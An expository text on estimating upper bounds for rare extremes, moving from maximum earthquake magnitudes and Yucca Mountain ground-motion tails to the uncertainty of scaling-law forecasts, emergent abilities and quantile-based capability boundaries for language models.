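Seismologists describe the sizes of earthquakes with the Gutenberg-Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. The b value, usually near 1, sets this rate. To include a maximum, statisticians cut the distribution off at a magnitude M and try to estimate M from a catalogue of past earthquakes.

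Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl (2011), in *Estimation of the maximum magnitude in the framework of a doubly-truncated Gutenberg-Richter*, showed that estimating the maximum magnitude M from recorded earthquakes often fails. At any level of confidence, the interval for M has a positive chance of having no finite upper end. Take a region with 100 recorded earthquakes above magnitude 4, the largest of magnitude 6, and a b value of 1. If M were infinite, each earthquake would have a 1% chance of exceeding magnitude 6, so the chance that none of the 100 did would be 0.99^100, or 37%. A statistician therefore cannot reject any value of M above 6 at the 95% confidence level, and the upper limit is infinite.

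The limit would be finite only if the largest observed earthquake were surprisingly small, about magnitude 5.5 or lower in this example, so a region with an ordinary earthquake history gives no upper limit. An analyst can get a finite limit by assuming in advance that M lies below some value, but Holschneider and colleagues found that the result then depends so heavily on the assumption that the intervals are "essentially meaningless".

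*Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues, 2014), by the same group, examines the simpler question of whether a catalogue can at least tell two candidate ceilings apart. The test needs about 90 earthquakes within one magnitude unit below the lower ceiling to miss a higher one only once in 10,000 cases. Without a ceiling, one in ten of the earthquakes above the start of that range would exceed the lower ceiling, so the chance that none of 90 would do so is 0.9^90, a little under 1 in 10,000. If the lower ceiling is magnitude 8, the test requires a catalogue of about 100,000 earthquakes above magnitude 4.

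Japan has perhaps the best earthquake catalogue in the world, with 180 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 9 between 684 and 2012. Even there, a test of whether the maximum magnitude was 9 or unlimited missed the unlimited case about 7% of the time. In north-western Switzerland and its surroundings, a high-risk area with four nuclear power plants, one study found that seismologists would need roughly 500 to 3,700 years of complete records, depending on the zone, to distinguish the lowest from the highest maximum magnitude in a safety assessment.

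Some statisticians are more hopeful. *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) argues that recent methods for distributions with a cut-off tail can estimate the end point, using earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands as its case. These methods still need enough large earthquakes for the cut-off to show in the data, so the problem remains in regions with few of them.

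Holschneider and colleagues recommend replacing the largest possible earthquake with the largest one expected in a stated period. Zöller, Holschneider and Hainzl (2013), in *The Maximum Earthquake Magnitude in a Time Horizon*, give the formula for a known b value. The probability that no earthquake in the period exceeds magnitude m is:

1 / [1 + (T_f/T)·(1 − F(m))]^(n+1)

T is the length of the record, n is the number of earthquakes in it, T_f is the length of the future period, and F(m) is the share of earthquakes below m. If the 100 earthquakes in the example came from 100 years of records, the 95% limit is magnitude 7.0 for the next 50 years and 9.3 for the next 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the future period raises the limit by one unit of magnitude. The limit is finite and has a clear meaning, but it assumes earthquakes keep occurring at the same rate, and over long periods it extrapolates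 the Gutenberg-Richter law far above any magnitude in the record.

The Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011 far exceeded the ceiling implied by Japan's official forecasts. Those forecasts had divided the offshore fault into segments and put the expected earthquakes at roughly magnitude 7 to 8.2, depending on the segment. The earthquake broke several segments together and reached magnitude 9.0, releasing about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake. Some seismologists had also argued for a low ceiling on physical grounds, because they thought old, cold sea floor slid under a continent without producing the very largest earthquakes. The Sumatra earthquake of 2004 had already weakened that theory.

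The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had designed it for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but one of about 14 metres arrived. Geologists had already found sand carried far inland by an earthquake and tsunami in the year 869, which cast doubt on the 6-metre maximum. The owner itself had calculated in 2008 that a large earthquake near the ocean trench could produce waves of more than 15 metres, but had not raised the defences. This supports the conclusion of Holschneider and colleagues that long-term geological evidence can narrow the uncertainty about a maximum, while more measurements from the same few centuries add little.

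### When the tail has no limit

Engineers who set no upper limit can make the opposite error, as they did at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury its most radioactive waste. The rules required analysts to consider events with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring over 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million per year. In the probabilistic earthquake study completed in 1998, experts described the scatter in ground shaking with a distribution that had no maximum.

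In the earlier example, if the earthquake comes every 10,000 years, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million corresponds to shaking that only 1 in 10,000 such earthquakes would exceed. That shaking is 3.7 standard deviations above the median, or 0.4 × e^(0.6 × 3.7) = 3.7 g. The Yucca Mountain calculation also included the experts' uncertainty about the formulas, which made extreme shaking more probable. The predicted shaking reached roughly 10 g, with ground speeds of around 10 metres per second. Instruments have rarely recorded accelerations above 2 g.

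In 2007, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney of the US Geological Survey calculated, from how much stress the rock can store and transmit to the site, that the ground at the depth of the repository could not move horizontally faster than about 3.6 metres per second. The probabilistic study's estimates exceeded this limit at probabilities below about 1 in a million per year. Other geologists studied precariously balanced boulders near the site, which strong shaking would have toppled long ago.

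The 1998 result was therefore extremely cautious, but its stated probability was wrong, and a designer who relied on it would have spent money protecting against shaking that cannot occur. The error came from an assumption about the tail of the distribution, where there were no data, and the Tohoku forecasts failed there too. Physics and old geological evidence corrected both the overestimate and the underestimate.

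### How far the comparison with AI holds

Physical theory is the weakest part of the analogy. A seismologist can calculate how much stress a rock can bear, but nobody can calculate the highest skill at finding software vulnerabilities that a model of a given size could have. The term E in the scaling law limits how low the loss can go, but no accepted formula converts loss into that skill. Physical limits outside the model do constrain some dangerous plans, since bacteria take time to grow and no computer can try every possible 128-bit encryption key. But each of these limits applies to only one route to the harm, and an attacker who cannot guess the key may still steal it.

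The record for AI is also short. Fithian's refit of the time horizons used 26 AI systems, and even Japan's catalogue of 180 large earthquakes over 1,300 years was insufficient. A developer could do as dam engineers did and collect the strongest results for other companies' models, then judge which of them its own model might match with the same tools. This would give a much larger catalogue than one company's tests, and it would need the same kind of judgement as moving the Smethport storm. The developer could also scale up each result for better prompting or more computing power. But multiplying the gains together assumes that they are independent, and that assumption failed for moisture and updraughts. A better tool may help a model more when the model has more computing power to use it.

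Extreme rainfall and AI capability are both changing, but AI capability is changing much faster. Designers of two recent dam projects in Colorado added 7% to their rainfall estimates to allow for warming from 2020 to 2070. An AI time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 7% in about three weeks. Dam engineers can treat the climate as nearly constant during construction and revise their estimates every decade, but a bound based on last year's AI models is already out of date. The National Academies added "a specified climate period" to the definition of probable maximum precipitation. Specifying the period is even more important for AI, where a bound needs a date and a named model.

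Storms and earthquakes do not respond to the defences that engineers build, but people who want to misuse a model keep trying new prompts and tools and share the ones that work. A yearly probability makes sense for rain because nobody is trying to cause heavier storms. A model's chance of exceeding a bound depends on how many people try and how skilled they are, so it can rise after release even if the model does not change. Groningen is the closest of the natural cases, because gas extraction causes the earthquakes there and the producer's decisions change the hazard. But the producer was not trying to cause larger earthquakes, whereas AI developers want each model to be more capable.

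An AI developer can limit a model's tools and computing power and claim an upper bound on its capability only within those limits, whereas a dam designer cannot limit the rain over a valley.

The greatest advantage AI developers have over dam engineers is that they can test the system directly. Engineers cannot produce a 10,000-year storm to test a spillway, so they rely on catalogues, models and physical argument. Testers can run a finished AI model thousands of times on the task in question, or on a safe stand-in. These tests are evidence only about the attempts the testers thought to make, and storm catalogues similarly miss storms where nobody looked for them. But testers can fill their gap by running more tests, while hydrologists have to wait for more storms. Developers do not have this advantage while a model is still in training.

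## Why the intervals on fitted scaling laws are too narrow

Developers who use a scaling law to forecast an unfinished model often put an interval around the fitted values. The optimistic end of that interval is a poor upper bound on the finished model's capability, because the interval usually covers only the scatter of the small training runs around one chosen curve. In the best-known case, the researchers miscalculated even that limited interval.

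### How researchers fit the curve

To fit a scaling law, researchers train a ladder of models that vary in size (N) and amount of training data (D). They use the same recipe for every model, meaning the same design, data mixture and method of choosing training settings. They then measure each model's final loss (L) and look for the values of E, A, B, a and b that bring the formula L = E + A·N^(-a) + B·D^(-b) closest to those losses.

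Most papers that fit scaling laws follow the method of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose paper is known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced. For each run, the method takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss, which is roughly the percentage error of the prediction. The Huber loss then turns each error into a penalty. It squares errors smaller than 0.1% and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, so that one bad run cannot shift the curve much. The average penalty is the fitting loss, which measures how well the curve fits the runs and is separate from L, the measure of how well a model predicts text.

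A program then searches for the five values with the lowest fitting loss. The search can only reduce the loss from its starting point, and the loss has many local minima, so a single search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore searched from 4,500 starting points, a grid of five values of E, six each of A and B, and five of each exponent. They kept only the best result.

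Researchers usually compute the interval with a bootstrap. From 240 runs, they draw 240 at random with replacement, so some runs repeat and others are left out, and fit the curve again. They do this several thousand times and take the middle 80% of the fitted values as an 80% interval. This is a confidence interval for the fitted curve, not a prediction limit for the next model. The method also assumes that the runs are independent and the formula is correct.

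### The Chinchilla interval

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, redid the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss.

The Epoch researchers' sharpest criticism concerned the exponent that determines how a developer should divide a compute budget between parameters and data. As the budget C grows, the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^s, where s = b/(a + b). If s is one half, model size and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated s to be between 0.454 and 0.455. The Epoch researchers estimated 0.513, far outside that interval, with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, about 50 times the width of the original.

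The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. The Epoch researchers would have needed 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, to make their interval 50 times narrower and match the original. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported "over 400" runs and had probably done fewer than 500. With 500 runs, their interval was too narrow by a factor of √(600,000/500), or about 35. An 80% interval that is 35 times too narrow would contain the true value only about 3% of the time, even if it were centred in the right place.

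A lead author on the original paper later explained the cause. The team had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it reached the best fit. The same thing happened in every repetition of the bootstrap, so the fitted values barely moved from where they started. They agreed closely with one another as a result, which made the estimates look precise.

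The early stop also distorted the central estimate. The original values imply an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens of training data per parameter, but DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model with 20, a ratio that its two other methods supported. The corrected fit also gives about 20, and it raises the loss floor E from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift of four standard errors. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original values predict a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97. With ten times the parameters and data, the predictions are 1.81 and 1.89, so the gap widens with scale.

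Researchers have known about this mistake since 2024 and can avoid it, but distant forecasts remain imprecise even with a correct bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, their fit was compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Curves that agree on the data and diverge beyond it

Two quite different curves can fit a ladder of training runs almost equally well, because a curve that falls steeply to a high floor looks much like one that falls gently to a lower floor. For example, 2.00 + 1.00·C^(-0.30) and 1.88 + 1.10·C^(-0.23) would fit almost equally well if the runs covered compute budgets from 1 to 1,000 units.

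| Compute | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| 300,000 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

Within the ladder, the two curves never differ by much more than 1%, which noise in the runs could easily hide. Beyond the ladder they diverge, and the first curve requires about 20 times as much compute as the second to reach a loss of 2.03. The first curve never goes below 2.00 at any budget, while the second is already below that level at 300 times the range of the ladder.

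*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The authors generated ten artificial observations between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise, and fitted a curve with one floor, one coefficient and one exponent. Two fits had fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12%, and both were provably within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the training range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. A standard fitting program would have returned one of them, depending on its starting point.

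The two researchers built that example to be ambiguous, from a curve whose exponent changes partway, so it shows only that the problem can occur. They also examined four real ladders: the Chinchilla runs, Meta's runs for Llama 3, a set from Apple, and an open set called Delphi. Apple's has 149 runs, and the others have between 81 and 133 each. They fitted the usual five-parameter law to each ladder and recorded its fitting loss. Then they searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training budget. The compute these curves implied for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

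Part of that range comes from a poor search for the best fit, not from ambiguity in the data. With a starting grid close to the Chinchilla one, the standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, and the further a fit is from the best, the more curves can beat it. A finer grid usually narrows the range but may not. On the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points led to a better fit than 3,125 did. The range may also be too narrow, because Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search to find the extreme curves and may have missed wider ones.

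### The certified envelope

To fix this, they report the whole range of forecasts from curves that fit nearly as well as the best one, and prove that the range is complete. They call this a certified prediction envelope.

1. They rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss for every run in the ladder. To do this, they measure scale relative to the smallest run and replace each exponent a with e^(-a).
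2. They take a box of parameter values, with a lowest and a highest value for each parameter. The two extreme corners give the lowest and highest loss that any curve in the box can predict for a run. If the observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss by at least the distance to it. Adding up these unavoidable misses gives a minimum fitting loss for the box.
3. If that minimum already exceeds the tolerance, such as 1% above the best fit, they discard the box. Otherwise they cut it in half across its widest side and repeat the calculation.
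4. To find the highest forecast at a larger scale, they always work next on the box whose top corner gives the highest prediction there. They stop when every curve in that box fits within the tolerance, allowing a small slack. A mirror-image search finds the lowest forecast.

An upper bound on capability comes from the lowest loss forecast, because a lower loss means a more capable model. Each search took at most 45 seconds for the three-parameter example, but the calculation still takes too much compute for five-parameter laws at tight tolerances, so the ranges on the four real ladders are not certified.

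The certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the envelope contains every curve of the chosen form that fits within the tolerance. The tolerance has no probability attached to it, so the result is not a 95% limit. With only ten observations, curves whose fitting losses differ by much more than 1% could be equally plausible. The guarantee also holds only within a stated range of parameter values and for one choice of penalty.

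A more serious omission is uncertainty about the form of the curve. In the artificial example, the certified envelope at 3 × 10^23 FLOP runs from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239, but the formula that Mlodozeniec and Frei used to generate the data gives a loss of about 0.045. The true loss is well below the envelope, which is the direction that matters for safety. The generating curve has no floor, but the fitted formula includes one to approximate the change of exponent, so every forecast levels off too early.

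The data contained a warning, since the fitting loss corresponds to an average miss of about 6%, three times the noise. Developers often could not see such a warning because they would not know the size of the noise. In all four real ladders, each observation comes from a single run with one random seed (the number that sets a model's random starting point and the order of its data). Developers would need to repeat some runs to learn how much of the scatter is chance.

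Researchers also use different functional forms in practice. The formula in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper, which made scaling laws popular, has no floor. Other researchers add a further exponent to the Chinchilla formula. An analyst could compute an envelope for each form and take the widest range, though that would still leave out the forms nobody has proposed.

### Shared errors and changing recipes

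The bootstrap treats runs as independent, but the runs in a ladder, like successive models from one developer, are not. Suppose 240 runs fall into 24 groups of ten, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of an average over the runs is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent, so an interval that ignores the correlation is too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. The bootstrap also doesn't capture any error that all 240 runs share.

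Poor tuning is one such error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each scale before picking the best. The scaling law was not visible with four combinations and was still unreliable with 16. It appeared with 64, but they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

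Small models are harder to tune, so a scaling law fitted after too little tuning is too steep. In one set of experiments, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random tries comes close is therefore 1 − 0.921^4, or 28%, for the small model and 73% for the larger one. With so few tries, small models look worse than they are, and the fitted curve predicts too low a loss for larger models. This overstates the next model's capability, which is a cautious error when setting safety margins.

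A scaling law describes one training recipe, and developers rarely keep a recipe for long. Improvements to the recipe can make models better than the law predicts. Kaplan and colleagues had advised adding parameters much faster than data, and several large models that followed this advice were trained on too little data for their size. Hoffmann and colleagues used more data per parameter, and their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat larger models. An interval around the old law, however carefully calculated, would have applied only to models trained the old way.

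Averaging can also hide trends that matter. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* and tracked the loss separately on different kinds of test text. The total loss followed clean trends, but the gaps in loss between kinds of text changed with scale in different ways. A tight fit to the total loss is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a model improves on a single programming language or branch of chemistry.

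### From training loss to task performance

A developer who has forecast the loss still has to predict task performance from it, and the interval on the scaling law includes none of the uncertainty in that step.

This step magnifies errors. Suppose accuracy on a task follows an S-shaped curve, halfway up at a loss of 1.95, and climbs steeply around that point:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(60·(L − 1.95)))

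The original Chinchilla values gave a loss of 1.92 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the corrected values gave 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. On this curve, accuracy is 85% at the lower loss and about 19% at the higher one, so the choice of values determines whether we would predict that the model can do the task.

Many tasks do not follow any simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with loss. After the usual transformations, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models get larger before it improves.

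Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same perplexity, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes this is true. The finding lets a developer replace one model with another in an experiment, but it does not let them predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached. It also does not apply when the training data change. And it covers only pretraining, whereas frontier developers go on to use reinforcement learning, which can add skills that the pretraining loss does not reflect.

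Margins are hardest to set for tasks on which performance jumps. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Wei and colleagues described such "emergent abilities" in 2022: smaller models do no better than chance, and beyond some size performance rises well above it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from the way researchers score the task. For example, if an answer is ten tokens long and counts only when every token is right, a smooth rise in the chance of getting each token right, from 50% to 70% to 90%, raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The score stays near zero and then jumps, even though the probability of getting each token right improves steadily.

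*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description that the open-model project Marin published with one of its Delphi models, explains that accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, while the probability assigned to the correct answer improves smoothly. Marin's researchers therefore fit their scaling law to the probabilities and convert the forecast into accuracy with an S-shaped curve estimated from other developers' models. This helps in setting a safety margin, because a developer can see the probability rising on a dangerous task while the score is still zero. The later jump in the score still reflects a real change in capability when a task requires a complete answer, since an exploit works only if every step is right.

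Newer work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size, trained the same way from different random seeds, often split into those that solve a task reliably and those that fail completely. The share that succeeds grows with model size. The 2026 paper followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten seeds for each size, and found that skills also appear abruptly within a single run, when the model learns which earlier words in a text it needs for the task.

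If three out of ten training runs that differ only in their random seed solve a task, the average accuracy is about 30%, yet hardly any single model scores near 30%. A developer usually trains only one large model, so it needs to know that there is a 30% chance the model has the skill, which an interval around the average accuracy doesn't show. These were small models, and nobody has trained a frontier model ten times to see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) that fails a dangerous task may be followed by one that passes, with little change in the loss between them.

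### Where the fitted laws have held up

Some tests of scaling laws have gone well, on ranges that the table sets out.

| Work | Fitted on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Chinchilla runs, 44 million to 16 billion parameters | The same runs with altered parameter counts | Best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter |
| Marin | Delphi runs up to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP | One run of 10^23 FLOP | Forecast within 0.2% of the final loss |
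| Hu and colleagues | Models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters | The last 80% of new runs, including models up to 12 billion parameters | 77.6% of accuracies inside the 80% interval |

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the Chinchilla paper was unclear about how many parameters its models had. Three ways of counting them differ by up to 15.2%. The researchers refitted the scaling law with each count, and neither the five fitted values nor the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter changed meaningfully. They conclude that developers can still rely on the ratio.

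That conclusion concerns how to allocate a given budget, and it is weaker evidence about the loss a much larger budget would reach. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every model's parameter count by a constant, as a researcher might by counting the vocabulary table differently, the fitted floor E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. They call this a gentle rise, but it is large for a forecast far beyond the fitted runs, since the corrected Chinchilla fit puts a 70-billion-parameter model's loss only 0.16 above the floor. They tested the law on the same runs they fitted it to, so they did not examine extrapolation.

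Marin's researchers recorded their forecast in advance, and the largest Delphi run, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, finished within 0.2% of the predicted loss. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, an error of that size for such a model equals about 11% in compute, far less than the 14-fold to 146-fold ranges in *Ambiguous Fits*, which includes Delphi as one of its four ladders. Both results can be right, because the runs alone were consistent with very different curves and the fit that Marin chose turned out to be a good one. A careful recipe that the team held constant across scales probably helped. But this was one forecast of a model's loss, and a developer cannot learn from one success how often the same method would fail.

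The third result is valuable because it was checked repeatedly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) dropped the fixed formula and trained a neural network to forecast the accuracy of other models. The network was trained on 144 recorded runs, each scored on 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 accuracy histories. It receives the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, plus the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining accuracies. It also gives a low and a high estimate by fitting quantiles.

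Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws, even though Hu and colleagues gave those laws the true future loss. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the outcomes, and those of a version that saw only the past accuracies contained 74.6%. These intervals are slightly too narrow, a far smaller fault than a 35-fold error. The formulas did worst on unfamiliar models, with around four times the error they had on new seeds of familiar ones. This supports the researchers' view that part of the trouble with scaling laws comes from assuming a single shape of curve.

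The test still falls short of what a safety margin requires. The network forecasts the rest of a run already under way, so it extrapolates to at most about five times the compute it has seen, while the ladders above were extended 300-fold. The tasks were all classification, such as multiple-choice questions, and none involved writing a program or carrying out a long plan. Even a perfectly calibrated 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the result will be above its upper end, and the actual figure in the test was about 11% if the misses split evenly between the two ends. A developer who accepts only a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold would need the 98th percentile, but Hu and colleagues trained the network to predict percentiles only up to the 90th.

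## Fitting the upper edge of performance instead of the mean

Hu and colleagues used quantile regression to train their network to predict the 90th percentile of accuracy. The technique fits a curve that a chosen share of the data should lie below, instead of fitting one through the middle of the data and adding a margin. An analyst can choose the 98th percentile or any other. Researchers have now applied the technique to language models, using training compute.

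### How quantile regression works

An ordinary fit penalises a miss equally whether the curve is too high or too low, so the curve ends up near the middle of the points. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, uses an unequal penalty called the pinball loss. For the 98th percentile, the penalty is 0.98 per unit of distance for a point above the curve and 0.02 for a point below it. If the curve predicts 60, the penalty is 9.8 when the model scores 70 but only 0.2 when it scores 50.

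Suppose a flat line has five of 100 models above it. Raising the line slightly removes 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 units of penalty per unit of height and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the line should go up. If only one model is above it, raising the line removes 0.98 and adds 1.98, so it should come down. The amounts are equal when two models are above the line and 98 are below, which puts the line at the 98th percentile. A computer fits a curve the same way, adjusting its parameters to minimize the total penalty.

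A curve fitted to the 98th percentile of scores can follow changes in their spread, whereas adding a fixed margin to an average curve assumes that scores are equally spread at every scale. But the fitted curve is itself a central estimate of the 98th percentile, so it is not yet a tolerance limit.

### Capability boundaries

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted the 98th percentile of benchmark scores against training compute and called the resulting curves capability boundaries. They took about 5,000 results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable parameters, and tested more than 2,000 other models themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026.

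Each data point is a model after post-training, the further training that turns a raw "base" model into an assistant or a specialist. Zhang and colleagues plotted its score against the compute used to pre-train its base model, so hundreds of variants of one base model share the same horizontal position. The curve is:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and L is the height of the rise. The parameters a and β set where the rise occurs and how steep it is. The researchers did not allow β to be negative, so the curve never falls as compute grows, and it levels off at y₀ + L. A more flexible rising curve matched later models slightly less well.

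Zhang and colleagues had two reasons for not fitting the highest score at each level of compute. That score tends to rise with the number of models people build, even if the models are no better on average, and it depends entirely on outliers. For example, one variant of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark and 48% on hard mathematics, while the next best variants of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The variant's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its maker tuned it to the tests, although Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

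The table gives the boundaries at 10^24 FLOP, from a fit that did not separate the models by date.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of academic subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Lvl 5 | The hardest competition mathematics problems in its set | 53.9% |
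| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

### Tests on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it, with a target of 98%. On average, the S-shaped curve missed that target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

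On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within 2 points of the 98% target. That is good stability for a forecast, but up to 4% of models could be above the boundary, twice the intended rate. A developer whose harm-to-cost ratio justifies safeguards at a 2% risk would need coverage closer to the target.

The average error of 2.2 points is also less impressive than it looks, because a line drawn at a score of 100% would have every model below it and a coverage error of exactly 2 points. Such a line would be useless, since it would not rule out any score. The pinball loss does penalise it. If models scored 40% on average, the line's loss would be about 0.012 per model, more than twice the fitted curve's loss of 0.005 on later models. Anyone comparing upper bounds therefore has to check both how often models exceed them and how far above the data they lie.

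The stronger evidence comes from about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. The boundaries fitted on the leaderboard stayed above the best of these models on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

### The mathematics exception

On MATH Lvl 5, too many models from the summer of 2024 scored above the boundary fitted on earlier models. The boundary on IFEval failed in the same way, but less severely. After the leaderboard closed in March 2025, newer models again exceeded the mathematics boundary, mostly those with a lot of training compute.

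In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues modelled the 98th percentile as a function of parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A developer who had treated 3% as a ceiling for models of that size would have underestimated the later limit by 91 percentage points.

That fit uses model size rather than compute, and the two don't always rise together. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, using the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. Longer training may therefore explain part of the rise. But 94% is far above the 53.9% in the table for a similar amount of compute. When the boundary is moving, a single curve fitted to several years of models describes none of them well and is too low for the newest.

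Post-training probably explains much of the movement. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the boundary. On MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval they were far below it, so better post-training could raise scores without more pre-training compute.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares 29 open base models by "capability density", the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by that model's actual number of parameters. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, performance that takes about 160 billion parameters today could take 13 billion in a year. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model.

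Facts do not compress in the same way. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, whose answers a model cannot work out and must have stored. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas Li calculated that the density trend would have implied 1.29 points. Zhang and colleagues found that the limit for 13-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%, but that benchmark mixes knowledge with reasoning, and larger models kept a clear advantage on it.

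For safety margins, the distinction suggests that a boundary will go out of date faster for some dangers than for others. Finding a flaw in software is probably closer to mathematics, because a model can reason from the code it is given, while recalling an obscure laboratory procedure is closer to stored knowledge. Nobody has fitted these boundaries for dangerous tasks over several years, so this is an inference from ordinary benchmarks.

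Researchers also disagree about how much compute explains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a statistical study published in 2026, attributes 77% of the best model's performance in 2022–23 to scale, and 88% by early 2025. It also found that the least compute needed to reach a given score had fallen rapidly. Compute can therefore be a good guide to the performance of the largest models even as a boundary for smaller ones becomes outdated.

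### What a safety version would need

Zhang and colleagues built their boundaries to help developers plan a compute budget, and the choices that suit this purpose cause problems in a safety case.

The curve is meant to have 2% of models above it, but it doesn't show how far above it they are. An analyst could fit the 99.9th percentile instead, but there is too little data. Counting only base models with at least ten variants, each period contains about 360 to 1,100 models, so only 7 to 22 are in the top 2% and at most one would be in the top 0.1%.

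*Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016), an overview of the field, gives the rule of thumb that ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when fewer than about 30 points per explanatory variable are expected to lie beyond the curve. In the simulations in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009), ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, while intervals based on extreme value theory contained it close to 90% of the time. Intervals of the second kind are already available, and using them would bring the boundary closer to a tolerance limit.

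Extreme value theory can also extend the curve beyond the data by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the top few observations exceed a high threshold. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies this to the largest error a neural network might make. The paper argues that such errors have a finite maximum, but standard estimators often gave a distribution without one, so it uses a new estimator that forces the maximum to be finite. Earthquake engineers had the same problem, and a safety analyst would too.

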